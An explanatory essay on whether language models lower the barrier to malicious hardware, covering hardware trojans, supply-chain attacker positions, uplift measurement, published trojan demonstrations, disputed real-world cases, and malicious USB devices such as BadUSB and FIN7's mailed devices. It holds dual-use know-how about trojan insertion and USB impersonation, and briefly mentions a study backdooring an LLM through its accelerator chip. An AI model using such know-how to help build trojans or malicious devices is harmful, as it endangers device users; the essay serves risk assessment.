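# How Much Language Models Lower the Barrier to Malicious Hardware Design

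## Hardware attacks and what it means to lower the barrier

Malicious hardware is a chip, circuit board or device that someone has built or altered to harm its user. Examples include a processor with a secret way past its own security checks and a USB stick that poses as a keyboard and types commands into its owner's computer. Engineers worried about such hardware long before large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce prose and computer code. Part of the worry is that software depends on hardware but has few ways of checking it. Engineers also cannot patch a finished chip as they would patch software, as Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues observe in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*.

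Language models now produce hardware designs too. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) surveys this work and describes a move from coding assistants to agents, which are models that run design tools themselves and correct their output over many steps. The survey lists easier malicious design as one of the dangers. How seriously to take that danger depends on which parts of making hardware are difficult and on what "easier" means.

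### From specification to user

A chip begins as a specification, which states what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Designers then describe its behaviour in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog. HDL code looks like an ordinary program, but it describes circuits that all operate at once. Designers do most of this work at register-transfer level (RTL), where they state which values the chip stores and how logic transforms them from one clock tick to the next.

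Most firms buy some parts of a chip, such as a memory controller or an encryption unit, as ready-made blocks from outside suppliers. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (Maragkou and Jantsch, 2023) notes that suppliers usually lock these blocks to prevent copying, so the buyer has to treat them as black boxes. Checking them takes time and money, and buyers do not always do it.

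Synthesis then automatically translates the RTL into a network of logic gates. Other programs place the gates on the silicon and draw the wires between them. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. Sending that file for manufacture is called tape-out.

Most chip design firms don't own a factory. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, in plants that cost billions of dollars, and everyone else sends them layouts. After the factory makes the chips, technicians test them, package them and load any secret keys. A board maker then solders the chips onto a circuit board, the device maker installs firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), and distributors deliver the product to its user.

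Someone can interfere at nearly every point along this route, but what that person can reach varies a great deal.

| Position | What the attacker can reach | What the attacker usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The specification, the RTL and all that follows from them | Freedom from colleagues' reviews and tests |
| Supplier of bought-in blocks | One block, in every product that contains it | Knowledge of the rest of the chip |
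| Maker of design tools | Every design that customers run through the tool | Knowledge of what a given design is for |
| Factory | The complete layout | The RTL and the designers' explanations |
| Board assembler or distributor | Finished chips and boards, sometimes firmware | A way to change the silicon, short of replacing the chip |
| Person with brief physical access | The ports, board and firmware of one device | Time, and reach beyond that device |

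Hardware attacks can begin before a chip reaches the factory, so the table includes the tool maker. *Hardware Trojan* (Tehranipoor, 2021), a set of university lecture slides, lists design tools among the ways a malicious circuit can enter a chip at the design house.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, scores the threat at 10 when a malicious designer, integrator (who combines the blocks) and manufacturer work together to corrupt a chip. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scale only ranks the threats, so a drop of four should not be read as twice as important as a drop of two. The designer adds more to the threat than the manufacturer does because the designer understands the inside of the chip, while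 the manufacturer has to add something to a design that other people made.

Maragkou and Jantsch reach much the same order by considering cost. A supplier who corrupts one block may reach many products, while a factory attacker gets a single design and may first have to reverse-engineer it, which takes money, time and specialist skill. They add that for most of the malicious circuits they reviewed, the attacker needs both knowledge of the design and access to it.

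A language model might supply some of the knowledge needed for a hardware attack, but it cannot give anyone the necessary access, such as a job on a design team or a contract with a factory.

Official guidance separates the two in a similar way. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue that sorts threats to custom chips into 18 categories, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. These range from tampering with design requirements to corrupting bought-in blocks. Companion guidance rates each threat on access, technology, investment, value of effect and targetability, according to a summary by Rambus, a supplier of chips and design blocks. A model's help would most plausibly affect the technology factor and perhaps investment.

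### Trojans, triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a circuit. Most trojans have two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, and the payload is the harm it then does. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves as specified.

Researchers' standard classification of trojans uses five attributes: the stage at which the attacker inserts the trojan, the level of description at which the change occurs (RTL, gates, layout and so on), how it is activated, its effect, and its location on the chip. The *Trojan Taxonomy* on Trust-Hub, a website where hardware-security researchers share test material, adds physical characteristics such as size. Stage, activation and effect matter most here.

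The stages follow the route above: specification, design, fabrication, testing and assembly. Testing differs from the others because the danger, as Trust-Hub explains, is that someone manipulates the tests so that an existing trojan stays undiscovered. Rekhi and colleagues hold that an attacker can insert a trojan into the chip itself only during design, integration or manufacture. Their list is shorter mainly because the longer one also covers the connections between chips on a board.

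Some trojans are always on. Others activate under an internal condition, such as elapsed time or temperature, or an external one, such as a user's input or a signal from another component. Trojans that activate only under rare conditions are hard to find. Factory tests check for manufacturing defects, and a chip without defects can still contain an unauthorized function.

In this classification, a trojan can change what the circuit does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a detection method built on language models, still sorts trojans by these four effects.

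The difficulty of an attack varies widely across this scheme. Changing the behaviour of a small circuit in RTL is a modest programming job for someone who already has access to the code, but adding gates to a finished layout without upsetting its timing takes a specialist. A result about the first task is weak evidence about the second, so the significance of a claim that a model "designed a hardware trojan" depends on which task it concerns.

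### Firmware, USB devices and reconfigurable chips

Much malicious hardware contains no altered silicon. Rekhi and colleagues note that trojans may also be in circuit boards or firmware. An attacker who replaces firmware changes the software stored in the device and leaves the circuit alone, which is closer to ordinary programming than to chip design. The attack can happen after the device has left the factory, and the maker can sometimes repair the damage with an update.

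Malicious USB devices require even less of the attacker. Such a device exploits a computer's trust in whatever is plugged into it, for example by identifying itself as a keyboard. The chip inside may be an ordinary one running malicious firmware. The attacker needs a way to get the device plugged into the victim's computer, but doesn't need a factory or a position in a supply chain.

Whether all of this counts as a "hardware attack" is partly a matter of convention. The NSA's 2026 guidance on custom chips, for example, excludes firmware, as Rambus notes. I think the boundary matters mainly because a general statement about hardware attacks can be true of USB sticks but false of processors.

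Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fall somewhere in between. A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), has its function built into the silicon, whereas an FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic that a configuration file turns into a particular circuit. Engineers write the same kind of HDL for both and run synthesis on it, but for an FPGA the end product is a file that they can load in minutes and replace later.

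NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) groups FPGAs and fixed chips together as components whose function is custom or configurable, but the threats to them only partly overlap. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to protecting FPGAs, lists ten threats. Several would apply equally well to a fixed chip, such as a corrupted purchased design block or a doctored copy of the design software. Another, swapping the configuration file on a device already in use, applies only to FPGAs, because their design can be changed for as long as they are in service. An FPGA also lets a student or researcher test a circuit on real hardware for the price of a development board, without a tape-out.

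### What uplift means

Uplift is the gain an attacker gets from using a model. In its simplest form it is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

Both rates must refer to the same kind of attacker, the same task and the same allowance of time and money. The comparison group works without the model but still has search engines, textbooks and existing design tools, so a model that repeats a clear textbook explanation provides little uplift. At least one AI developer's safety policy includes this condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold that counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and makes the fair criticism that the policy never defines how much uplift is "material".

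Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents the inconsistent usage. The research institute RAND has applied the term to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. An uplift figure in OpenAI's sense does not show what a person could have done with a search engine.

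Biology offers a good worked example. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The main test was to complete a core sequence of three tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few successes.

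*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems on a screen, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That result can be described as a gain of 12 percentage points, a success rate more than three times as high, or an odds ratio of 4.16, which the study reports first. The two ratios sound much more alarming than the difference. Ratios are common in this literature, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use one in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* for the gain in an attack's chance of success. Ratios are a legitimate measure, but a tripling from a very low base can still leave most attackers failing.

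The contrast between screen and laboratory also applies to hardware. RTL is text that a simulator can check, but soldering a board or getting a device onto somebody's desk is physical work. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so their percentages are a poor guide to what a novice could do today. Their more useful finding is the gap between knowing a procedure and carrying it out.

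### Four senses of a lower barrier

People who say that AI "lowers the barrier" may mean that novices can now do what only experts could do before, that experts do it faster, that it costs less, or that more people try. These are separate claims. A difference in success rates does not measure all of them, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The formula above best fits the claim about novices. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI tools to help novice criminals, but "from a low base" and mainly with opportunistic attacks. For skilled attackers, it instead predicted better discovery of unknown software flaws and more automation.

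Models can make people faster without raising their success rate. In the laboratory trial, people with models successfully grew cells about six days earlier than those without, though the groups did not differ on the main test. An expert who already succeeds nearly every time has almost no room for uplift in the strict sense, but a model might let them finish a month's work in a week.

Manufacturing a custom chip is expensive, and even a model that wrote flawless RTL for free would not reduce that expense. A malicious USB device, however, costs very little to manufacture.

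Lowering the barrier can also increase the number of people who try. As an invented example, suppose that 100 experts attempt an attack and 20% succeed, and that models lead another 900 novices to try, of whom 1% succeed. Successful attacks rise from 20 to 29, while the overall success rate falls from 20% to 2.9%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accounts for this by using a separate success rate for the additional attempts that AI enables. In its model of cyberattacks, AI draws less skilled people towards the most demanding targets, and most of these people fail.

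Murray and colleagues make the same separation in their estimates of cyber risk, which combine the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm per success. Across nine scenarios, they found that no single factor accounted for most of the added risk and that AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. These results rest on the judgement of experts and of language models simulating experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. I therefore rely more on their list of factors than on their estimates.

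### What different kinds of evidence can show

Hardware attacks from before language models help establish a baseline for judging how much the models lower the barrier. If people had already carried out an attack cheaply and without help, there was little barrier left for language models to lower.

Tests on ordinary design work measure skills that an attack would also need. A model that cannot design a working circuit is unlikely to be much use for designing a malicious one. A good score is weaker evidence that a model would help an attacker, because these tests do not measure access, concealment or manufacture.

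Laboratory studies, in which researchers have models insert trojans, come closer to the harmful task itself. But the researchers are usually specialists, and they give the model the victim's design, which may be the hardest thing for a real attacker to get. Competitions bring in people of more varied skill, but their results don't show how much the model helped unless some entrants worked without one.

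Only a controlled comparison provides both rates in the formula, and its result holds only for the people, task and model version the researchers chose.

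## Malicious chips before language models: demonstrations and alleged cases

Small academic teams built malicious processors years before language models could write usable HDL. Their papers record how much of the design they changed, who did the work and what access they assumed, so they are the best public evidence of what a chip-level attack required without a language model. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and much of it is still disputed.

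### Three demonstrations

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) describes how King, Tucek and colleagues altered an open-source processor so that an attacker could log in to any account on the computer. The alteration added 1,341 logic gates to about 1.8 million (0.08%) and 117 lines to a design of 11,195 lines. The team did not need a factory, because they ran the processor, with Linux, on an FPGA board and carried out the login attack there. They were two professors and four doctoral students at the University of Illinois, according to the university's Information Trust Institute (*Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*, 2008).

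An engineer could type 117 lines in an afternoon. The team needed expertise to know what those lines should be and where in the processor they belonged, and they could read the whole design because it was open source. Any uplift from a language model on a task like this would have to come from understanding the design, since the code takes so little time to type.

In 2008, King and colleagues doubted that amateur hackers would bother with something as expensive as malicious hardware. They expected governments, organised criminals and terrorist groups to pay for it if the attack was valuable enough. They did not test this forecast.

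The second demonstration altered the silicon itself. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), which extended work first presented in 2013, described trojans made by changing a chip's dopants, the impurities a factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. These trojans add no gates or wires. One target was the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, and the trojan made the generator's numbers much easier to guess. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* reported that the weakened generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard US government test suite for random numbers. Nobody has found such a trojan in an Intel product.

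*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that this kind of trojan can only convert circuits already on the chip, which makes a sophisticated trigger hard to build. Ordinary testing is more likely to expose a trojan without such a trigger.

As an alternative, the five researchers, at the University of Michigan, developed A2. They added as little as one gate to the finished layout of an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked on the real chips, and a varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger it. The chips belong to the 65-nanometre (nm) manufacturing generation, according to *Malicious Hardware*, a page from Rice SIMS, a laboratory that worked on A2. Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips.

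Yang and colleagues had to pay for a tape-out because the trojan relied on analog effects, and no existing software could fully simulate its interaction with the digital processor. They also assumed a tightly constrained attacker, who had the layout but could not enlarge the chip or move anything on it, did not know how the customer would test it, and had to reverse-engineer part of the design.

The number of gates or lines of code in a trojan is a poor guide to how hard the attack is to carry out. From 2008 to 2016, the smallest published processor trojan shrank from about a thousand gates to one, but the attack became harder. The 2008 trojan needed people who could read and edit HDL, while the 2016 one needed analog circuit designers and a place in the production chain after the design was complete.

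### A contest at 7nm

In these projects, nobody was trying to stop the attackers. Knechtel and colleagues added an opponent in a contest that ran from October 2022 to March 2023, when language models could do little chip design. The results appeared in December 2024.

The organisers used commercial design software to lay out six circuits that perform encryption or related operations. They used a freely available academic imitation of a commercial 7nm process. Competing teams of defenders then rearranged the layouts to leave no room for a trojan. They had to keep each circuit working at full speed and obey every manufacturing rule, and they could not simply plug the gaps with filler. A separate team of attackers tried to insert 36 trojans, six for each circuit, designed to leak secrets, corrupt results or waste power. Each trojan added less than 0.5% to the number of cells, the small standard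 blocks of logic that make up a layout.

Even defending took a good deal of skill. Fourteen teams registered, but only four got through the qualifying round. The others mostly blamed a shortage of people or time. The 23 designers on the four remaining teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours, or about 141 each, while the three attackers spent about 1,080 hours, or 360 each. The organisers had recruited the attackers for their experience of designing real chips and of hardware security, so a novice would presumably have needed far longer, if they had succeeded at all.

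The contest assumed that the attackers worked inside the factory, so they had the complete layout, the manufacturing rules and the library of cells. The organisers also told them each circuit's timing limits and which parts held sensitive data. A real attacker would have to steal those last two details or work them out from the layout, and the 1,080 hours don't include that work.

The defences made the attackers' job harder. Most attempts during the contest either failed or produced a layout that broke manufacturing rules, and even one such fault can make a layout impossible to manufacture. The attackers could fit every trojan into every protected layout with their most aggressive settings, but the resulting layouts usually had faults. Still, no defence was complete. The winning team had removed every sizeable gap from one of its layouts, and the attackers still inserted a trojan there without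 breaking any manufacturing rules.

The attackers then kept improving their methods until November 2023, while the defenders' layouts stayed the same. Against the three best teams, the number of insertions that software alone completed without faults rose from 1 to 18 out of 108, or about 17%. The paper's headline figure is 84% because it also counts attempts that the attackers believed they could finish by hand. They repaired a number of faulty layouts and used their expert judgement to estimate how many of the rest were repairable.

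Knechtel and colleagues conclude that the threat is realistic. That seems right about the layout, given an insider with this much access and skill. But they did not manufacture any of the chips, and they acknowledge that tests on finished chips might have exposed the trojans.

Most of the 1,080 hours presumably went into developing methods, since each automated attempt took only tens of minutes. The team released its layouts, trojans and software for other researchers to build on, so a study of uplift at this level would have to give the same material to the group working without a language model.

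### Looking inside finished chips

A trojan that fits into a layout may still be visible in the finished chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors could find small changes by comparing electron-microscope images of a chip with its design files. The test used four real chips from four generations, with ten changes to find in each.

| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
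|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The chips had already been made, so the team could not put trojans into them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that one member instead altered the design files, and the others looked for the mismatches without knowing where they were. This is much the same problem as checking an altered chip against its original design files.

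All three misses were cells swapped for other cells. The inspectors found every added cell in all four generations. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, since the trojans in the 7nm contest also consisted of added cells. But the newest chip in the inspection study was 28nm, and nobody has run the same public test on a 7nm chip.

The overall rate of 37 out of 40 may also overstate how well inspection would work against a real attacker, who would choose changes that are hard to see. Puschner and colleagues placed theirs at random. To find out how much this matters, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and asked whether the misses came from poor pictures, which better microscopes could fix, or from the cells themselves.

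Both contributed, but the cells were the harder problem. In every generation, the researchers found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in the images. The 28nm library had five pairs that their method could not tell apart at all. The 90nm and 40nm libraries had one each, and the 65nm library had none. The researchers expect newer generations to be worse, though they had data from only one 28nm library.

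To show what an attacker could do with this, the team altered two versions of a small processor, changing three cells in one and two in the other. In simulation, both versions ran every program with the highest privileges. The team never manufactured them. They concede that this trojan is always on, so an ordinary program would reveal it as soon as it tried to do something forbidden. A version that waited for a trigger would need considerably more changes and more skill.

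The same study has encouraging results for defenders. Its new detection method detected all the swapped cells from the 2023 test, including the three that the earlier method had not detected, although it also produced more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65nm chip. Designers can also avoid using cells that look alike, which increased the 28nm processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%.

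The larger limits on inspection are practical. Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so a buyer can check only a sample. The inspector also needs the original design files, which a company has if it designed the chip but normally lacks if it bought the chip from a catalogue. Working out a chip's circuit without them could take up to a week and cost up to $250,000 per chip, according to a magazine article from 2000 that King and colleagues cite.

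Researchers have also studied attacks on the chips that run AI. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) splits a backdoor between a language model and its accelerator chip, and reports success rates of up to 99.9%. The attack assumes a malicious supplier with access to both, and the results do not include physical tests of the chip.

### Alleged and confirmed cases

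In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, a security company, made the best-known claim about a backdoor in a commercial chip. They reported finding one in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military and civilian customers. A secret key gave access to functions that were supposed to be locked. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any way around its customers' security. It said the key gave access to a factory test facility, which it disabled in the chips it shipped.

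Some press reports blamed China, although the researchers had given no evidence of Chinese involvement. Other specialists thought that the manufacturer had left a debugging feature in the chip, as manufacturers often do. The argument was therefore mainly about intent. A forgotten test function can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor, but it is not a trojan.

The claim has nonetheless entered the literature as fact. Rice SIMS cites the Cambridge work for the statement that trojans "are found in commercial chips". Becker and colleagues, writing two years after the Cambridge report, stated that no hardware trojans had been reported in practice. They evidently did not count the Cambridge case, and they were right to exclude it on the public evidence.

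A discovery in 2024 raised the same difficulty. Philippe Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab found a secret key that worked on every card of a widely used model of contactless access card, whose chip came from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. The mass-produced chip definitely contained hidden access, but nobody has shown who wanted it there or why. This is a confirmed case if every undocumented means of access counts as a trojan, but there is no public evidence of malice.

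In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's accounts. Investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021.

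Nobody has produced one of the boards for independent examination. If thousands of servers had carried an extra component, an example should have turned up by now, and its absence counts heavily against the story as published. Even if the story were true, it would describe a component added to a circuit board, not a change to the server's own chips.

The evidence for states tampering with equipment in transit is much better. King and colleagues mention that Soviet agents intercepted typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to capture whatever the staff typed. According to the NSA's history of the affair, 16 machines were bugged, and some were in use for years before American investigators found them in 1984. An internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how NSA staff intercepted shipments of network equipment,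 installed implants and sent the packages on to their buyers.

In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. For decades the company sold machines with deliberately weakened encryption to governments around the world. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the purchase in 2020. This is the clearest known case of an attacker in the designer's position. Because the agencies controlled the design team's managers, they had no need to hide a trojan from them.

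In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time, and two-way radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged that he had approved the operation, and press investigations traced the pagers to front companies that Israeli intelligence had set up to sell them. The case matters for the baseline because the attackers gained access by becoming the victims' supplier, but it is not evidence of a trojan in a chip.

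King and colleagues also list consumer products that shipped with malicious software, such as a batch of Apple's iPods in 2006, and note that none of their examples involved a malicious circuit. As of December 2026, there is still no publicly confirmed case of a malicious trojan in the silicon of a mass-produced chip. Recent warnings are often about other threats. For example, *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026), a trade-press article from 30 November 2026, names counterfeit chips and ways to bypass server firmware security.

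One near exception is a September 2013 New York Times report, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had found ways into some commercial encryption chips. The newspaper said the agency had done this either by working with the manufacturers to insert backdoors or by exploiting flaws. The report did not name any chips or establish which method was used, so it does not confirm a trojan, but it does make it harder to believe that no state has ever tried to insert one.

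### Two readings of a thin record

Perhaps there are few known cases because there are few attacks. Altering a chip is slow, and the attacker has to commit to the change months before the chip reaches a victim. A mistake can ruin the product, and a factory caught cheating could lose its customers. Anyone able to tamper with a chip usually has easier options, such as replacing the firmware, intercepting the delivery, exploiting an ordinary software flaw or, easier still, using a malicious USB device. The leaks about the NSA and Crypto AG also exposed a great deal of tampering with equipment. If trojans in mass-produced chips were common, those leaks or later ones would probably have identified at least one.

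The other possibility is that attacks happen and go undetected. A trojan with a rare trigger may never activate while anyone is observing it. Few buyers inspect their chips, fewer have the design files they would need, and a government that did find a trojan might prefer to keep it secret. There is little reason to think that people would notice a few altered cells among a million more readily than they noticed earlier tampering. The typewriters went unnoticed for years in a building whose occupants expected to be spied on, and Crypto AG's customers used its machines for decades.

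The scarcity of documented cases is fairly good evidence against widespread trojans, since each additional compromised chip and victim is another chance of discovery, but it does little to rule out a few careful operations against chosen targets.

If hardware trojans are common but undetected, some attackers already have the skills to make them, and a language model would mostly save them time. If trojans are rare because few people have those skills, models might relieve the shortage. But if they are rare because people with access to chips have easier ways to attack, help with the design will not persuade those people to insert trojans.

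The confirmed cases point towards the second explanation. In each, the attackers had physical access to the equipment or controlled the company that sold it, and as far as anyone knows they used a simpler method than hiding a trojan in silicon. This evidence is biased, however, because simpler tampering is also easier to discover.

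## Malicious USB devices: an attack that was already easy

Since the mid-2010s, someone who wants a malicious USB device has hardly needed to design any hardware, because other people have designed it and published or sold the results. A language model can therefore add less to what attackers can already do.

News reports often use "USB attack" for both infected USB sticks and malicious USB devices. An infected USB stick is an ordinary storage device with malicious files on it. In a malicious USB device, the hardware or firmware itself does the harm, so the device can be dangerous even if it contains no files.

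### How a computer identifies a USB device

When someone plugs in a USB device, the computer requests its maker, model and serial number, then a list of its functions, such as storage, keyboard or camera. The operating system loads a driver for each function. In *SoK*, a survey of USB attacks and defences, Tian, Scaife and colleagues (2018) found that all the attacks they examined exploited the trust built into this arrangement.

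A computer cannot verify what a USB device reports about itself. *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (Angel, Wahby and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to an assumption that hardware may be faulty but is never malicious. If a USB stick's firmware lists a keyboard among its functions, the computer loads a keyboard driver and treats the device's input as the user's typing.

Many legitimate USB devices combine functions, which complicates a rule against storage sticks that also identify themselves as keyboards. A headset, for example, may include a keyboard function for its volume buttons alongside a microphone and speakers. Lists of approved devices don't solve the problem either, since they usually rely on the same details that devices report about themselves.

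USB's designers wanted devices to work as soon as people plugged them in, and they gave little thought to malicious ones. Tian and colleagues point out that the word "security" does not appear in the original 1996 standard. As late as 2014, the industry body in charge of USB argued that an attacker would need physical access to corrupt a device, and that consumers should make sure their devices came from a trusted source. Tian and colleagues object, reasonably, that consumers cannot find out where a device has been.

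### BadUSB and the tools that followed

In August 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell, of the German security company SRLabs, presented their BadUSB research at Black Hat, a security conference. Devices that looked like storage sticks but typed like keyboards already existed. Nohl and Lell showed that an attacker could also rewrite the firmware in an ordinary stick's controller, the small chip that manages the USB connection. SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* explains that very common controller chips had no protection against such rewriting.

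The summary of the Black Hat talk *BadUSB* (2014) describes a complete takeover of a computer and a USB virus that copied itself. Schneier (2014) noted in *The Fundamental Insecurity of USB* that malware on a computer could rewrite a stick's firmware, and the stick could then infect the next computer. Antivirus programs could not read the firmware, and reinstalling the operating system from an infected stick might not help. SRLabs concluded that no effective defences were known.

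SRLabs withheld its modified firmware, but the technique was soon within reach of others anyway. By the time Angel and colleagues wrote about the field, public software could make a cheap storage stick act as a keyboard, and at least one company sold a programmable keystroke device in a flash drive casing. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to try to break in, regularly used such tools. Angel and colleagues wrote that the cost of designing hardware had once been a barrier, but that "creating custom USB devices is now cheap, both in dollars and development time".

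Documents leaked in 2013 described an NSA device that hid a radio transmitter in a USB connector. Within a few years, long before a language model could have helped, people outside the agency had built an imitation into a USB cable. Tian and colleagues list it among the published attacks.

### Will anyone plug it in?

The attacker still has to get the device into a victim's computer. To measure how hard that is, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in April 2015 for *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016). They dropped the drives in the morning and afternoon at 30 places, including car parks, corridors, classrooms and pavements.

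The drives were harmless. They held files that looked like documents or photographs but were web pages, each with an image stored on the researchers' server. When someone opened a file on a computer with an internet connection, the researchers could tell from its request for the image which drive the file came from. The page explained the study and offered the finder a paid survey.

People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Someone plugged in the first drive within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours. Students began posting about the drives on social media on the second day, and some warned others not to plug them in, but people kept doing so.

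Tischer and colleagues put the success rate of such an attack between 45% and 98%. The upper figure assumes that everyone who took a drive plugged it in, but the paper also reports that finders returned 36 drives without connecting them. Subtracting these lowers the maximum to about 86%. The lower figure is probably too low for a malicious device, because a device that poses as a keyboard can act as soon as someone connects it, even if nobody opens a file.

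The researchers also varied how the drives looked:

| Appearance | Drives with a file opened |
|---|---|
| Attached to a set of keys | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Labelled "confidential" | 29 of 58 (50%) |
| Labelled as exam solutions | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| No label | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Labelled with the owner's contact details | 17 of 59 (29%) |

None of the labels produced a statistically significant improvement over a blank drive, but with about 60 drives of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. The contact details seem to have reduced the rate because they gave finders another way to reach the owner. Of the 62 people who gave valid answers to the survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive, 18% mentioned curiosity, and 68% had taken no precautions.

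A university campus may be an unusually easy target. Tischer and colleagues compare their result with a study for CompTIA, a trade association, in which researchers left 200 drives in busy public places in four cities and found a rate of only 17%. Tian and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security test in which 60% of dropped drives were plugged into government computers, rising to 90% for drives with an official logo. This suggests that disguise matters more in a workplace than it did on the campus. All these figures are about a decade old or more, and people who now share files online may be less interested in a stray USB stick.

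### Recorded campaigns

Criminals have used this method against companies. In January 2022 the FBI warned American businesses that FIN7, a cybercrime group, had been mailing malicious USB devices to transport, insurance and defence firms. According to the fullest account, The Record's *FBI: FIN7 hackers target US companies with BadUSB devices to install ransomware*, some packages appeared to come from the US health department and included letters about COVID-19 guidance. Others appeared to come from Amazon and held a gift box with a thank-you letter and a counterfeit gift card.

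Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *FBI warns cybercriminals have tried to hack US firms*, that the attackers sent the packages by ordinary post and courier between August and November 2021. Once connected, each device registered as a keyboard and typed commands that downloaded malware. In cases that the FBI investigated, the attackers gained administrator access, spread to other machines and deployed ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

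The devices carried a commercial brand, so FIN7 apparently bought them ready-made. HC3 (2022), a bulletin from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, mentions the same branding. Although FIN7 was a well-resourced criminal group, it evidently saw no need to design its own device, and put its effort into the parcels and the malware.

This was the FBI's second alert about the group's parcels. The first came in March 2020, after the security company Trustwave found one of the devices at an American hospitality firm. The Record reported only "several packages" in the later campaign and did not report how many employees plugged in a device. The case therefore confirms that the method works against companies, but it provides no success rate to compare with the campus experiment.

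Several more recent reports concern infected storage. *Microsoft finds USB worm that steals cryptocurrency through clipboard hijacking and Tor* (Constantin, 2026) describes malware that had been spreading since February 2026. According to *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本自衛隊系統遭侵入一年未察覺* (TechNews, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on Japanese press coverage, Japan's army used an infected USB stick on office equipment in a classified system for almost a year, until February 2025. These cases show that people still carry USB sticks between computers, including sensitive ones, but not that anyone built a malicious device.

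Security companies' figures on "USB threats" need careful reading for the same reason. A company usually counts what its own products detect on its customers' machines, and it may combine infected files and malicious devices in one total. It also has a commercial interest in the results. Reports on a single piece of malware are more informative, although they can't be used to calculate a rate of attack. For example, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) documents the return of a worm whose infrastructure police had seized in 2019.

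### How well defences work

Tian and colleagues compared 14 kinds of defence with eight kinds of attack and found no defence that covered all eight. They rated one kind, a firewall that filters USB traffic, as complete protection against devices that pose as something else, but only under certain assumptions. The ratings compare published designs, so they are no substitute for test results. None of the academic proposals was in wide commercial use by 2018.

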